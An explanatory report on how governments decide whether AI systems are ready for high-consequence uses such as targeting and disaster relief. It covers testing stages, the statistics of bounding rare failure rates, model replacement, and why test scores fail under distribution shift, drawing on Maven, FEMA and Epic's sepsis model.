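# Readiness of AI systems for high-consequence deployment and the adequacy of pre-deployment testing

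## How an AI system gets from a model to real use, and who decides it is ready

Governments and armed forces use AI systems to help pick military targets, assess benefit claims and map storm damage. Before such a system goes into service, an accountable person or body must make a readiness decision, which is a decision on whether to permit its use for a stated purpose under stated conditions. The purpose and the date matter as much as the system. Software that sorts archive photographs well enough may be unfit to pick targets. A fit system may become unfit when its developer replaces its model, the trained component that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label.

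The decision about whether a system is ready matters most in high-consequence deployment, meaning the use of an AI system where an error can cause death, serious injury, loss of rights or livelihood, or military escalation. US civilian agencies use a related category, "high-impact" AI. The White House budget office applies this label when AI output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect interests such as civil rights and human safety, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

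The official needs assurance, which is justified confidence, open to inspection by others, that the system will behave acceptably in the stated use. David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, developed a working definition, which the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) recommended to the Department of the Air Force (DAF). Under Tate's definition, a system is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorize its use in specified contexts. A trustworthy system dependably does its job and avoids doing undesirable things, and the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. Testers therefore have to study the users as well as the machine. Officials call the whole activity TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. It involves measuring what a system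 does, judging the result, checking the system against its specification and checking that it serves its purpose.

In a hypothetical example, a company sells an image-recognition aid that scans aerial photographs and proposes 1,000 items a day for human review. An army uses it to propose targets. A relief agency uses the same product after storms to flag damaged homes, so its staff can decide who gets help first. A false target can get civilians killed, and a missed home can leave a family without money for repairs. Whether the relief agency's use counts as high-impact AI would depend on how much weight its staff give the flags.

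GAO describes two real systems similar to the example. One is Maven, a Pentagon program that finds potential targets in imagery for people to assess. The other is a damage-assessment tool at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which the agency has since retired. FEMA officials found that the tool's model had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected more errors on imagery from regions not in its training data.

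### From a stated need to a system in service

The process starts with a document that states a need. The army in the example might require an aid that finds armoured vehicles in open country by day. In the US military, such documents now go through the Joint Forces Requirement Process, which replaced an older procedure in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. For a large program, a senior acquisition official then approves the start of each stage: studying solutions, maturing the technology, developing the product, limited production and full-rate production.

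Agencies sometimes acquire AI systems without first clearly defining what the systems should do. Maven officials told GAO that the Pentagon initially funded the program without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities quickly, and that they then could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. At another agency, a vendor of maintenance software supplied a chatbot nobody had asked for. A tester who later evaluates such a system has no agreed statement of what it is supposed to do.

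A contracting officer then signs the contract, which sets the price and what the testers will be able to see. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that standard clauses on "data" may leave out the data used to train and test a model, and those on "software" may leave out the model itself.

Laboratory testing, which the Pentagon calls developmental testing, runs alongside development. The developer and government testers produce performance figures, a list of known limits, and short documents (model cards and data cards) that describe the model and its data. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a binding manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, sets the rules for the data. Developers train the model on one set of examples and tune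 it on a second. They share a third set with the testers to measure the finished model. A fourth, independent set stays hidden from the developers, shares no items with the others, and includes conditions missing from the training data. For the image aid, it might hold photographs of snow-covered vehicles, or of a coast where no one collected training images.

At a readiness review, reviewers then consider the laboratory results, remaining risks and certifications to decide whether the system may go on to an operational test, in which its real users try the whole system under realistic conditions. Since soldiers will take part, a safety evaluator must also issue a written safety release. A military test agency runs the operational test and reports whether the system is effective and suitable for its mission. DOT&E, an independent Pentagon office set up by law to oversee weapons testing, reviews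 the plans for programs on its oversight list. In the traditional Air Force sequence that the National Academies describe, a system goes to the field if it passes and back to the laboratory if it fails. Civilian agencies have looser instructions. The budget office encourages them to test products before awarding a contract, and tells them to run any independent evaluation on data that the vendor cannot access and that resembles real use.

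Security authorization is a separate step, in which an authorizing official signs an "authorization to operate" and accepts the security risk of running the system on government networks. This approval doesn't cover whether the aid can tell a damaged roof from a half-built one. It can take longer than any other step. ExecutiveGov reported in 2026 that a Pentagon official put the wait at up to two years, long enough for a model to be out of date before anyone uses it. Congress has responded with mandatory timelines for authorizing officials who handle cloud-hosted systems, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

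For a large US military program, the acquisition official at the last decision point, who has the operational test results, decides whether the system is ready. Faster purchasing routes, including those for software and for urgent needs, can lead to fielding without the full series of decision points. For autonomous weapons, Pentagon directive 3000.09 adds two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding.

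It is unclear whether the army's image aid would get those two reviews. The Department of Defense's guidebook ties them to autonomous weapons in one passage and calls them mandatory for all AI-enabled systems in another. The guidebook defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and the aid only proposes targets. The directive's title, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", suggests that the reviews apply only to autonomous weapons. If so, a system that shapes a large share of a unit's strikes could reach the field without either review.

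The British cross-government framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* gives go/no-go decisions to senior responsible owners and governance boards. Responsibility is more divided in the American system, where different officials answer for a system's purchase, security and fielding, and the test agency answers only for its findings. This division raises the questions of who has the authority to accept each risk and who is accountable if the system fails. The National Academies include both in a list of questions for the Air Force to work through at each stage of a system's life.

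The last step is monitoring the system in use. Under the Department of Defense's manual, the program manager must specify in a post-fielding plan what will trigger a new test, and test organizations should support automatic alerts and the ability to revert to an earlier version of the model. In 2023 the National Academies found that Air Force operating units had neither the staff nor the equipment to monitor, retrain or recertify a model.

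### The model, the system and its users

An announcement that an AI system "passed its tests" can refer to a test of the model, of the system built around it, or of that system in the hands of its users. The Pentagon's AI office distinguishes these levels in its test frameworks and adds operational testing, which combines them under realistic mission conditions. (The office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026); "Department of War" is the Pentagon's current name for itself.) The *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* uses "testing" to mean checking the whole system and "evaluation" to mean assessing the model, while American testers use "evaluation" for judging results at any level.

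A test of the model needs only the model and a set of inputs with known answers. Testers feed the image aid photographs that experts have already labelled and count the hits and misses. Two numbers usually come out. Precision is the share of the model's proposals that are correct, and recall is the share of the real items that the model finds:

precision = correct proposals ÷ all proposals

recall = correct proposals ÷ all real items present

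If the aid has a precision of 90 percent in use, about 100 of its 1,000 daily proposals are wrong. To estimate its recall, someone has to search the original photographs independently, because the list of proposals doesn't include the homes or vehicles that the aid missed. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also evaluates frontier models mostly at this level, since a general-purpose model has no single system or user group around it.

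The system adds cameras, data links, maps, other software and a screen to the model. Any of these can cause errors even when the model works well. For example, the aid may recognize a vehicle correctly but attach the wrong coordinates to it. Engineers may also compress the model to fit a smaller computer, and the Department of Defense's manual tells testers to consider how that affects its behaviour. The department's guidebook says a dirty lens or new hardware can degrade the AI component, and advises adding components one at a time and testing after each.

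Testing with users examines what people do with the system's output. A single reviewer who takes all 1,000 proposals in an eight-hour shift has under 29 seconds for each, and a precision figure from the laboratory cannot show which errors that reviewer will catch. The guidebook calls for testers to measure whether users know the system's limits, whether they rely on it as much as its performance warrants, and how they cope when the workload spikes. It also says the test subjects should be representative service members, not engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. The manual adds a check on whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behaviour in time to prevent a bad outcome.

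The order of these tests affects cost, because the developer may have to return to the training data to fix a fault that shows up only with users. A pass at one level also does not count as a pass at the next. The army and the relief agency could share one model test, but they would still need separate tests with their own users, and probably separate system tests, since a targeting network and a disaster office's mapping software have little in common.

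### Why learned systems strain the process

The Pentagon designed its sequence of tests for aircraft, missiles and other machines that change little after they are built. The National Academies concluded that the process had worked well for most Air Force weapons for 70 years but fails for AI. Three features of learned systems account for much of this failure.

One difficulty is the lack of a full specification. An engineer can write down how a landing gear should behave, but nobody can write down every arrangement of pixels that amounts to a damaged house, which is why the model is trained on examples. Verification, which means checking a product against its specification, is therefore hard to do. *Statement 26*, from the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency, offers a partial solution, which is to compare the AI system with a reference, such as an earlier version or the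 same work done by hand. The relief agency could ask whether inspectors who use the system find more damaged homes than inspectors who don't. The comparison is only as good as the reference, though, and a system that improves on the old method can still make too many errors to be used for a strike.

Testers also cannot list every input an AI system might receive. Testers of physical machines cannot try everything either, but they can pick test points and interpolate. If an aircraft handles well at two altitudes, it will very probably handle well between them, and testers can use physics to predict the exceptions, such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound. From such tests they can state a system's operating conditions, which are the range of places, inputs, users and adversaries for which they have shown it to work. For an aircraft, these might include ranges of altitude and speed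 and the permissible weather.

Interpolating between test results is unreliable for learned models, because small changes in the input can produce large changes in the output. The Department of Defense's guidebook observes that the limits of acceptable performance may occur at scattered points throughout the range of inputs, rather than only at its edges, where a tester would expect them. In most cases no theory predicts where. For example, an aid that does well with the sun high and with the sun low may fail at some angle in between, with a particular roof colour. The guidebook concludes that standard statistical test designs tend to overestimate how predictable such systems are. It calls for measuring average performance with conventional designs and, separately, worst-case performance with a deliberate search for failures, in which each result guides the choice of the next test.

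The third difficulty is that the model keeps changing. Developers retrain it as conditions shift, and vendors replace it with newer products. Both the British framework and the National Academies call for a new test after such changes. The National Academies agreed with DOT&E that a system performing safety-critical or mission-critical work needs an operational test before a substantive update goes into use. That test might be a short one in simulation, and the National Academies expected the amount of testing to depend on how much had changed. Basing the amount of testing on the size of the change works best where the buyer can see what changed. When a commercial model arrives as a finished product, the buyer may have to retest broadly to find out.

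Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Pentagon's AI strategy, reports that the department wants the latest models in use within 30 days of public release. If one signature can take two years, the department cannot complete every approval step for each release at that pace. Either the steps become much faster, or some approvals will be based on tests of an earlier model.

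In 2023 the National Academies found that DOT&E had issued no formal guidance on testing AI across the Pentagon. The December 2024 manual filled that gap, but as issued it covers mainly supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with known answers, and it expressly excludes generative AI until test procedures mature. The image aid is the kind of system testers understand best, since an expert can look at a photograph and say whether the roof is damaged. A chatbot that drafts a target briefing has no comparable set of correct answers to test against, and its users will also use it for tasks that no one tested.

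## How much a passed test can prove: the statistics of rare failures

An expert can mark the image aid's answers right or wrong, so testers can at least count its errors. Even if they find none, the aid may still make errors in use. The highest error rate consistent with that result depends mainly on how many independent cases they tested.

### The bound for a test without failures

Suppose testers draw n cases at random from those the system will meet in service. The system fails on each with the same unknown probability p, regardless of how it did on the others. The chance that it gets through all n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers who want 95 percent confidence look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

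(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. This approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

Suppose experts check 3,000 of the image aid's proposals and find every one correct. The failure rate could still be 0.1 percent, or one false proposal a day at 1,000 proposals a day. To lower this upper limit to one a year, the experts would have to check about 1.1 million proposals without finding an error. A single error among the original 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1.6 a day. These figures cover only false proposals, and the homes or vehicles that the aid misses need a separate count.

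*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95 percent means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5 percent chance of a clean run. It is easy to misread this as a 95 percent chance that a system with a clean run is better than the bound. If an office tests 100 systems, of which 95 are just worse than the bound and five are excellent, about five bad systems will pass along with the five good ones.

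### When the test cases resemble one another

The bound assumes independent cases, and aerial photographs rarely are. Suppose the 3,000 images come from 100 scenes, with 30 images from each. Images of one scene share the light, the season and the style of building, so an aid that fails on one of them is likely to fail on others. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average:

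design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of images per scene and ρ is the correlation between the results for two images of the same scene. With 30 images and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, so the 3,000 images carry about as much information as 3,000 ÷ 9.7 ≈ 309 independent ones. Three divided by 309 is about 1 percent, so up to about ten false proposals a day remain possible, rather than one.

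This is an approximation, since the formula describes the variance of an average and was not designed for tests with no failures. Such a test also gives no estimate of ρ, because nobody can measure a correlation when every result is the same. Testers have to estimate ρ from earlier tests in which the aid failed, or assume a value. If images of one scene always succeed or fail together, the test amounts to 100 cases and the limit is about 30 false proposals a day. Adding scenes would help far more than adding images of the same scenes.

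Failures cluster in other kinds of software too. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several causes. A series of similar inputs may keep the software in a region where it fails, an initial failure may corrupt its internal state, or conditions may grow steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into a storm. They found that assuming test results are independent undermines a cautious reliability claim in some situations and makes little difference in others. In some of their scenarios, a run without failures justifies less confidence than a run with a few. A plausible reason is that isolated failures are evidence against clustering, whereas a run without failures is also consistent with a system that has not yet reached the region where it fails.

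Some evaluators of AI models already allow for dependence between test cases. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks AI agents pose when working in a user's files and applications, builds its cases from 76 source tasks. To calculate margins of error, its developers drew 76 tasks at random, with replacement, 5,000 times, keeping all the cases from each task together. Drawing cases individually would have counted variants of one task as independent evidence, which usually makes the margins too narrow. But the method needs some failures, because if no agent had failed, every draw would have contained zero failures and the calculated margin of error would have been zero.

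### Failure rates too low to test for

Testing becomes impractical when the acceptable failure rate is very low. The usual example is civil aviation, where a commonly quoted requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates the testing time for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

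Testers cannot avoid impractically long tests by fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from an experimental program. Its probability of failure per input fell from 98 percent after programmers removed one fault to under 0.1 percent after they removed six. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

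*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues: the faults that cause the most failures show up first, and those that remain are rarer and harder to find. In one command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper also shows that, for an assessor who starts with no view of the system, t hours without failure give only a one in two chance of another t hours without failure. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must therefore observe a billion such hours first or start with a very strong belief in the system.

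A developer's track record is weaker evidence than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance of success on the next product at (n + 1)/(n + 2), assuming that product resembles the earlier ones. After ten successes out of ten, the chance is 11 in 12.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock, made the same kind of argument about self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatal injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. To estimate a fatality rate of that size to within 20 percent, the fleet would need about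 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years, with 96 deaths expected in that time. Crashes and injuries are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles without any would be enough for the same test.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2025) objected to the assumed fleet of 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and 275 million miles in about five months. The arithmetic is sound, but 100,000 cars on public roads are already a deployed fleet, so their mileage comes too late to inform the decision to release them. In the same exchange, Strigini conceded that cars and roads do not stay the same for that long. He defended the calculation as a best case, useful for exposing safety claims based on far too little driving.

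Regulators certify aircraft even though no flight-test programme comes close to a billion hours. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that this is justified because the evidence at certification only has to support confidence in the first six months or so, when few aircraft of the type are flying. If those months pass without failure, that record supports confidence in the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

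Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a system gets one input a day in service and a test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. The image aid partly shares this advantage, because a computer can work through stored photographs much faster than an army can take them. The slow part is checking the answers, which would take an expert about 20 working years for 1.1 million proposals at two minutes each.

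### Counting what the assessor already knows

Most systems already have some evidence of their reliability before testing begins. Engineers may have verified a separate safety mechanism, or similar products may have worked well for years. Bayesian inference can combine such knowledge with test results. The assessor describes the unknown failure rate with a probability distribution, called the prior, then updates it as results come in. When tests produce few or no failures, the prior's exact shape can determine the conclusion, and assessors can rarely justify that shape.

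Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs that he or she can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some goal. The method then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's question in 2020. They considered an assessor who is 90 percent confident, before any road test, that a car's fatality rate is at least 100 times lower than that of human drivers. Under the least favourable prior consistent with that belief, the odds are 9 to 1 that the car is almost exactly 100 times safer than a human driver rather than only just worse. To be 95 percent confident that it is the safer car, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1. Each mile without a fatality improves the odds slightly, because the worse car is slightly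 less likely to complete it. The odds reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts with only 10 percent confidence needs 476 million miles.

The same formula applies to the image aid. Suppose the army will accept a failure rate of 0.1 percent and the developer was aiming for 0.001 percent. An assessor who is 90 percent confident that the developer succeeded needs about 750 independent cases without a failure, instead of 3,000. An assessor who is only 10 percent confident needs about 5,200.

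The method requires less testing only because the assessor starts with some confidence in the system, so the official should ask what supports that confidence. Zhao and colleagues had in mind cars with relatively simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means. A model that labels photographs has no obvious equivalent. Also, no amount of failure-free testing will support a claim stronger than the goal in the assessor's stated beliefs. Salako and Zhao found that when tests may be correlated, failure-free results eventually reduce the assessor's confidence if it starts too low.

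Officials may care less about a system's failure rate than about whether it will get through the next month without a failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives worst-case probabilities for that question too.

### When a new model replaces the tested one

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a reliability claim only if testers ran them on the version of the software the claim is about. When a vendor replaces the image aid's model, the count of clean cases goes back to zero. The labelled photographs remain useful if the new model's developer has not trained on them, and running the new model on them takes little effort.

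Discarding all the old results may waste information, since the new model is often supposed to be an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) reports that assessors often either reuse old evidence in full or throw it away. Conservative Bayesian inference offers a middle course, in which assessors state how confident they are that the new system is no worse than the old one.

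Even a small doubt about whether a new version of a system is as safe as the old one can greatly increase the testing it needs. In the 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues considered a car whose old version had driven the necessary 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further road testing. At 99 percent confidence, it needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80 percent, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version. The old version needed fewer because the assessor had 90 percent confidence that it met a very demanding goal, whereas the assessor believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

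At 80 percent confidence, additional miles driven by the old version at first reduce the testing that the new version needs, but later increase it. A very long clean record could mean that the old version was exceptionally good, in which case the new one could easily be worse.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied replacements for systems such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. In one example, the assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, its worst-case expected failure probability is 11 percent. Ten tests without a failure bring this down to 0.5 percent, and 1,000 bring it to about 0.1 percent. It stays there even after 10,000 such tests, because the assessor's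 stated beliefs allow for both systems failing on exactly one demand in 1,000.

To get below that floor, the assessor has to know more about the old system. One option is to justify a belief that the system may contain no faults. Engineers can sometimes do this for a small shutdown program, but not for an image model that is known to make mistakes. The other option is to establish a full probability distribution for the old system's failure rate, which requires a long, well-checked service record.

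Littlewood and colleagues showed that using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be no worse. Suppose the changes removed only the possibility of a very bad system and left a mediocre one in its place. A very bad system soon fails in testing, but a mediocre one can pass many tests, so a run without failures is less reassuring than it would have been for the old system.

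All of this depends on confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified that confidence in practice. They suggest that it could come from knowing that the change fixes a known fault or adds safety checks around an unchanged core. There is less reason for such confidence in a retrained or newly purchased model, because its answers can change on any input. Engineers have also misjudged the effect of using a system in a new setting. Littlewood and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket, whose designers reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4, mistakenly believing that the new flight conditions would be no more demanding.

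Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculated how much old evidence counts when only the setting changes. In their hypothetical example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no worse. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as winter scenarios accumulate. The researchers leave for future work the case where the software changes too. The relief agency would face that case if it bought a new model and used it in a new region.

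### Why finding faults faster does not give a failure rate

Most cases in random testing are easy and the system gets them right, so random testing can look like a poor use of money. Testers who deliberately search for failures, as the Department of Defense's guidebook advises, often find faults much sooner, for example by using photographs of snow-covered vehicles or images altered by an adversary.

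*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) sets out when targeted testing is more likely than random testing to find a fault. Suppose a system has one fault, which causes a failure in a fraction q of cases in real use. The chance that t random tests all miss it is (1 − q)^t. If each targeted test has a probability d of exposing it, the chance that t targeted tests all miss it is (1 − d)^t, so targeted testing is better whenever d is larger than q. If q is 0.1 percent, 1,000 random tests have a 37 percent chance of missing the fault. If d is 1 percent, 1,000 targeted tests have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing it.

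Targeted testing can also be worse than random testing at finding a fault. Suppose the fault lies in only one of 100 types of scene, and testers split 1,000 tests equally among them, so that each type gets ten. Random testing would give the faulty type about one test if it makes up 0.1 percent of real use, but about 200 if it makes up 20 percent.

The number of faults found is also a poor guide to safety, because faults differ widely in how often they cause failures. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini put the share at about a third in some large systems. At either share, a team could fix many faults and barely change the failure rate.

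To turn targeted results into a failure rate, testers need to know how often each type of case occurs in use:

overall failure rate = sum over all types of (share of use × failure rate within that type)

The table applies this to invented figures for the image aid.

| Conditions | Share of proposals in use | False proposals within the type | False proposals per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 95% | 0.1% | 0.95 |
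| Snow | 4% | 2% | 0.80 |
| Smoke | 1% | 20% | 2.00 |
| All conditions | 100% | 0.375% | 3.75 |

A test with equal numbers of each type would show an average failure rate of 7.4 percent, almost 20 times the rate in use. If the aid were used in a region where smoke accounted for 10 percent of proposals and daylight for 86 percent, it would make about 22 false proposals a day instead of four. Testers also have to sample fairly within each type, or correct for having chosen the hardest images. If they record only that they covered every type and found 40 faults, nobody can calculate a failure rate.

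Simulation can supply more cases of the rare types, but only if simulated failures occur about as often as real ones. Zhao and colleagues use invented data to illustrate a check for this. A car has 17 near misses in 500 real road scenarios (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 percent). The testers want to be 95 percent confident that the two estimates differ by no more than two percentage points, but these samples give only 83 percent confidence, so the simulator fails the check. The check works less well for the rare failures that matter most. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 scenarios, 500 real ones will almost certainly contain none, and a simulator that never produces the failure will appear to match reality.

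Weighting by frequency of use also assumes that the frequencies stay the same, and an enemy has good reason to change them. Once opponents learn that smoke confuses the aid, they can make smoke. For the army, a weakness that is rare in ordinary use may therefore matter more than its share of past cases suggests, and a targeted test is the best way to find it. The relief agency has less reason to worry about deliberate smoke, so an average over ordinary storm damage is more informative for it.

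## Why test scores fail to predict performance in use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. A statistical bound on a system's failure rate holds only if the test cases resemble those the system will meet in use, the score counts the errors that matter, and the system behaves the same way in the test as in use. These conditions fail for separate reasons, so fixing one may not help with the others.

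### When the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers built or tested a system and the data it meets in use. Even a change in how common the target is can spoil a good result. Suppose the image aid finds 90 percent of damaged homes and wrongly flags 1 percent of undamaged ones. If π is the share of homes that are damaged, then:

precision = 0.9π ÷ (0.9π + 0.01(1 − π))

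After a hurricane that damages 20 percent of homes, 96 percent of the aid's flags are correct. After a mild storm that damages 1 percent, only 48 percent are correct, although the aid judges individual homes just as well as before. An agency that can estimate the share of damaged homes can at least calculate in advance what share of the flags will be correct.

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to allow for. A model learns whatever features separate the categories in its training images. If most of the damaged homes in those images had missing tiles, the aid may identify damage by missing tiles, which won't work in a town with metal roofs. A test on other photographs of the same storms would not reveal the problem. The meaning of a feature can also change. A blue tarpaulin may indicate a leaking roof in one region and ordinary building work in another, and testers can discover this only by labelling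 new images from the second region.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Tucker, 2021), published in Defense One, describes a 2021 Air Force experiment, based on an account by Major General Daniel Simpson. A target-recognition program had learned from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. The program seemed to be right 90 percent of the time, but its actual accuracy was closer to 25 percent.

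In Simpson's account, the 90 percent was the program's own confidence. Many models attach a confidence score to each answer, and developers can adjust these scores to match the error rate on familiar data. The adjusted scores may not match the error rate on unfamiliar data, so operators can't count on low scores to warn them that the data has shifted. The figures come from one general's description of one experiment, so they don't show how often military systems fail this badly.

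Hospitals provide better evidence. Epic, a large American supplier of medical-record software, offered hospitals a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model on records from three health systems. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system.

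The researchers measured the model's area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model's recall was 33 percent, so it missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases. It raised an alert on 18 percent of all stays, with a precision of 12 percent. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time.

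New patients probably explain only part of the difference, because Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from the developer. In either case, the developer's figure was a poor guide for a hospital trying to predict how the model would perform on its own wards. Epic overhauled the model in 2022. According to the health news outlet STAT, the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 results describe the older version, but the problem they exposed is not specific to it.

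FEMA's damage-assessment model is more like the image aid, but there is less evidence about it. GAO doesn't report how often the model confused dwelling types, and officials had only predicted that it would have trouble in new regions. The officials shared advice on accuracy with the vendor but kept no record of it, and the agency extended its use of that vendor by 12 months. Other FEMA staff using the same contract elsewhere in the country, who would have most needed the warning about unfamiliar regions, could have missed it.

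### What hidden and local test data can show

Keeping test data hidden stops a vendor from training a model on the answers, but it does not make the data resemble real use. If the hidden photographs all show wind damage, for example, they are little help in predicting how the model will perform after a flood.

A hidden test set also becomes less informative each time testers use it to choose between versions. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 90 percent, and testers score each on 400 images. Chance alone moves a score by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 93 percent on average, and the vendor will offer that one. The gap between score and true accuracy is smaller when the versions fail on the same images, but the chosen version still needs a final test on images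 not used to choose it.

Local validation means testing the system on cases from the place where it will work, while hiding its output from decision-makers until the results are in. A hospital could run a sepsis model in the background for some months and compare its alerts with what happened to the patients. The relief agency could run the aid after one storm while inspectors work as usual.

Small organisations may not have enough cases to test a model locally. With 2,552 cases of sepsis, the margin of error on a recall of 33 percent is about two percentage points. A hospital with 20 cases would have a margin of about 21 points, too wide to tell a poor model from a mediocre one. Several similar hospitals could pool their cases, but the test would then be less specific to each one.

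An army cannot collect images of a war that has not started, but it can compare a system with its own analysts on the best operational data it has. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how the 18th Airborne Corps did this with Maven in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The comparison is useful because it indicates how hard the images were. If most analysts had failed on them, 60 percent could have been a good result.

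The latest public figures are from 2024. They do not show how well Maven performs now, since its software has had two years to improve and US forces have used it in a new theatre. Kane and Chaudhry note that nobody outside the program can say whether the gap has closed, widened or reversed. The figures also count identified objects, so they do not measure the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, which depends on what people do with each identification. Kane and Chaudhry want independent centres to repeat such comparisons on classified operational data for every new version of a model.

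### When the test measures the wrong thing

A test can use the right patients and still give a misleading score. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the earlier version of Epic's model did little better than chance when they counted only the scores it gave before doctors ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. Patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis have more tests and treatment in their records than other patients. A model can pick up these signs, and an ordinary accuracy test will then count its prediction as a success, even though the hospital is paying for a warning before doctors suspect sepsis.

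Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. It can fail in the definition of the ability, the choice of tasks, the scoring, or the claim drawn from the score. The test of the image aid could easily fail in the scoring. If experts label the test photographs from the photographs alone, they will miss the same flooded ground floors as the aid, because an intact roof hides them. The aid could then score 100 percent and still leave families without help. To detect these misses, the agency has to send inspectors to a random sample of homes, including ones the aid did not flag.

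General-purpose language models are harder to test because developers make much broader claims about them. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that had no clear or agreed definition. Only 16 percent came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty for comparing models. For the rest, a reader cannot easily tell whether a model scored higher because it is better or by chance.

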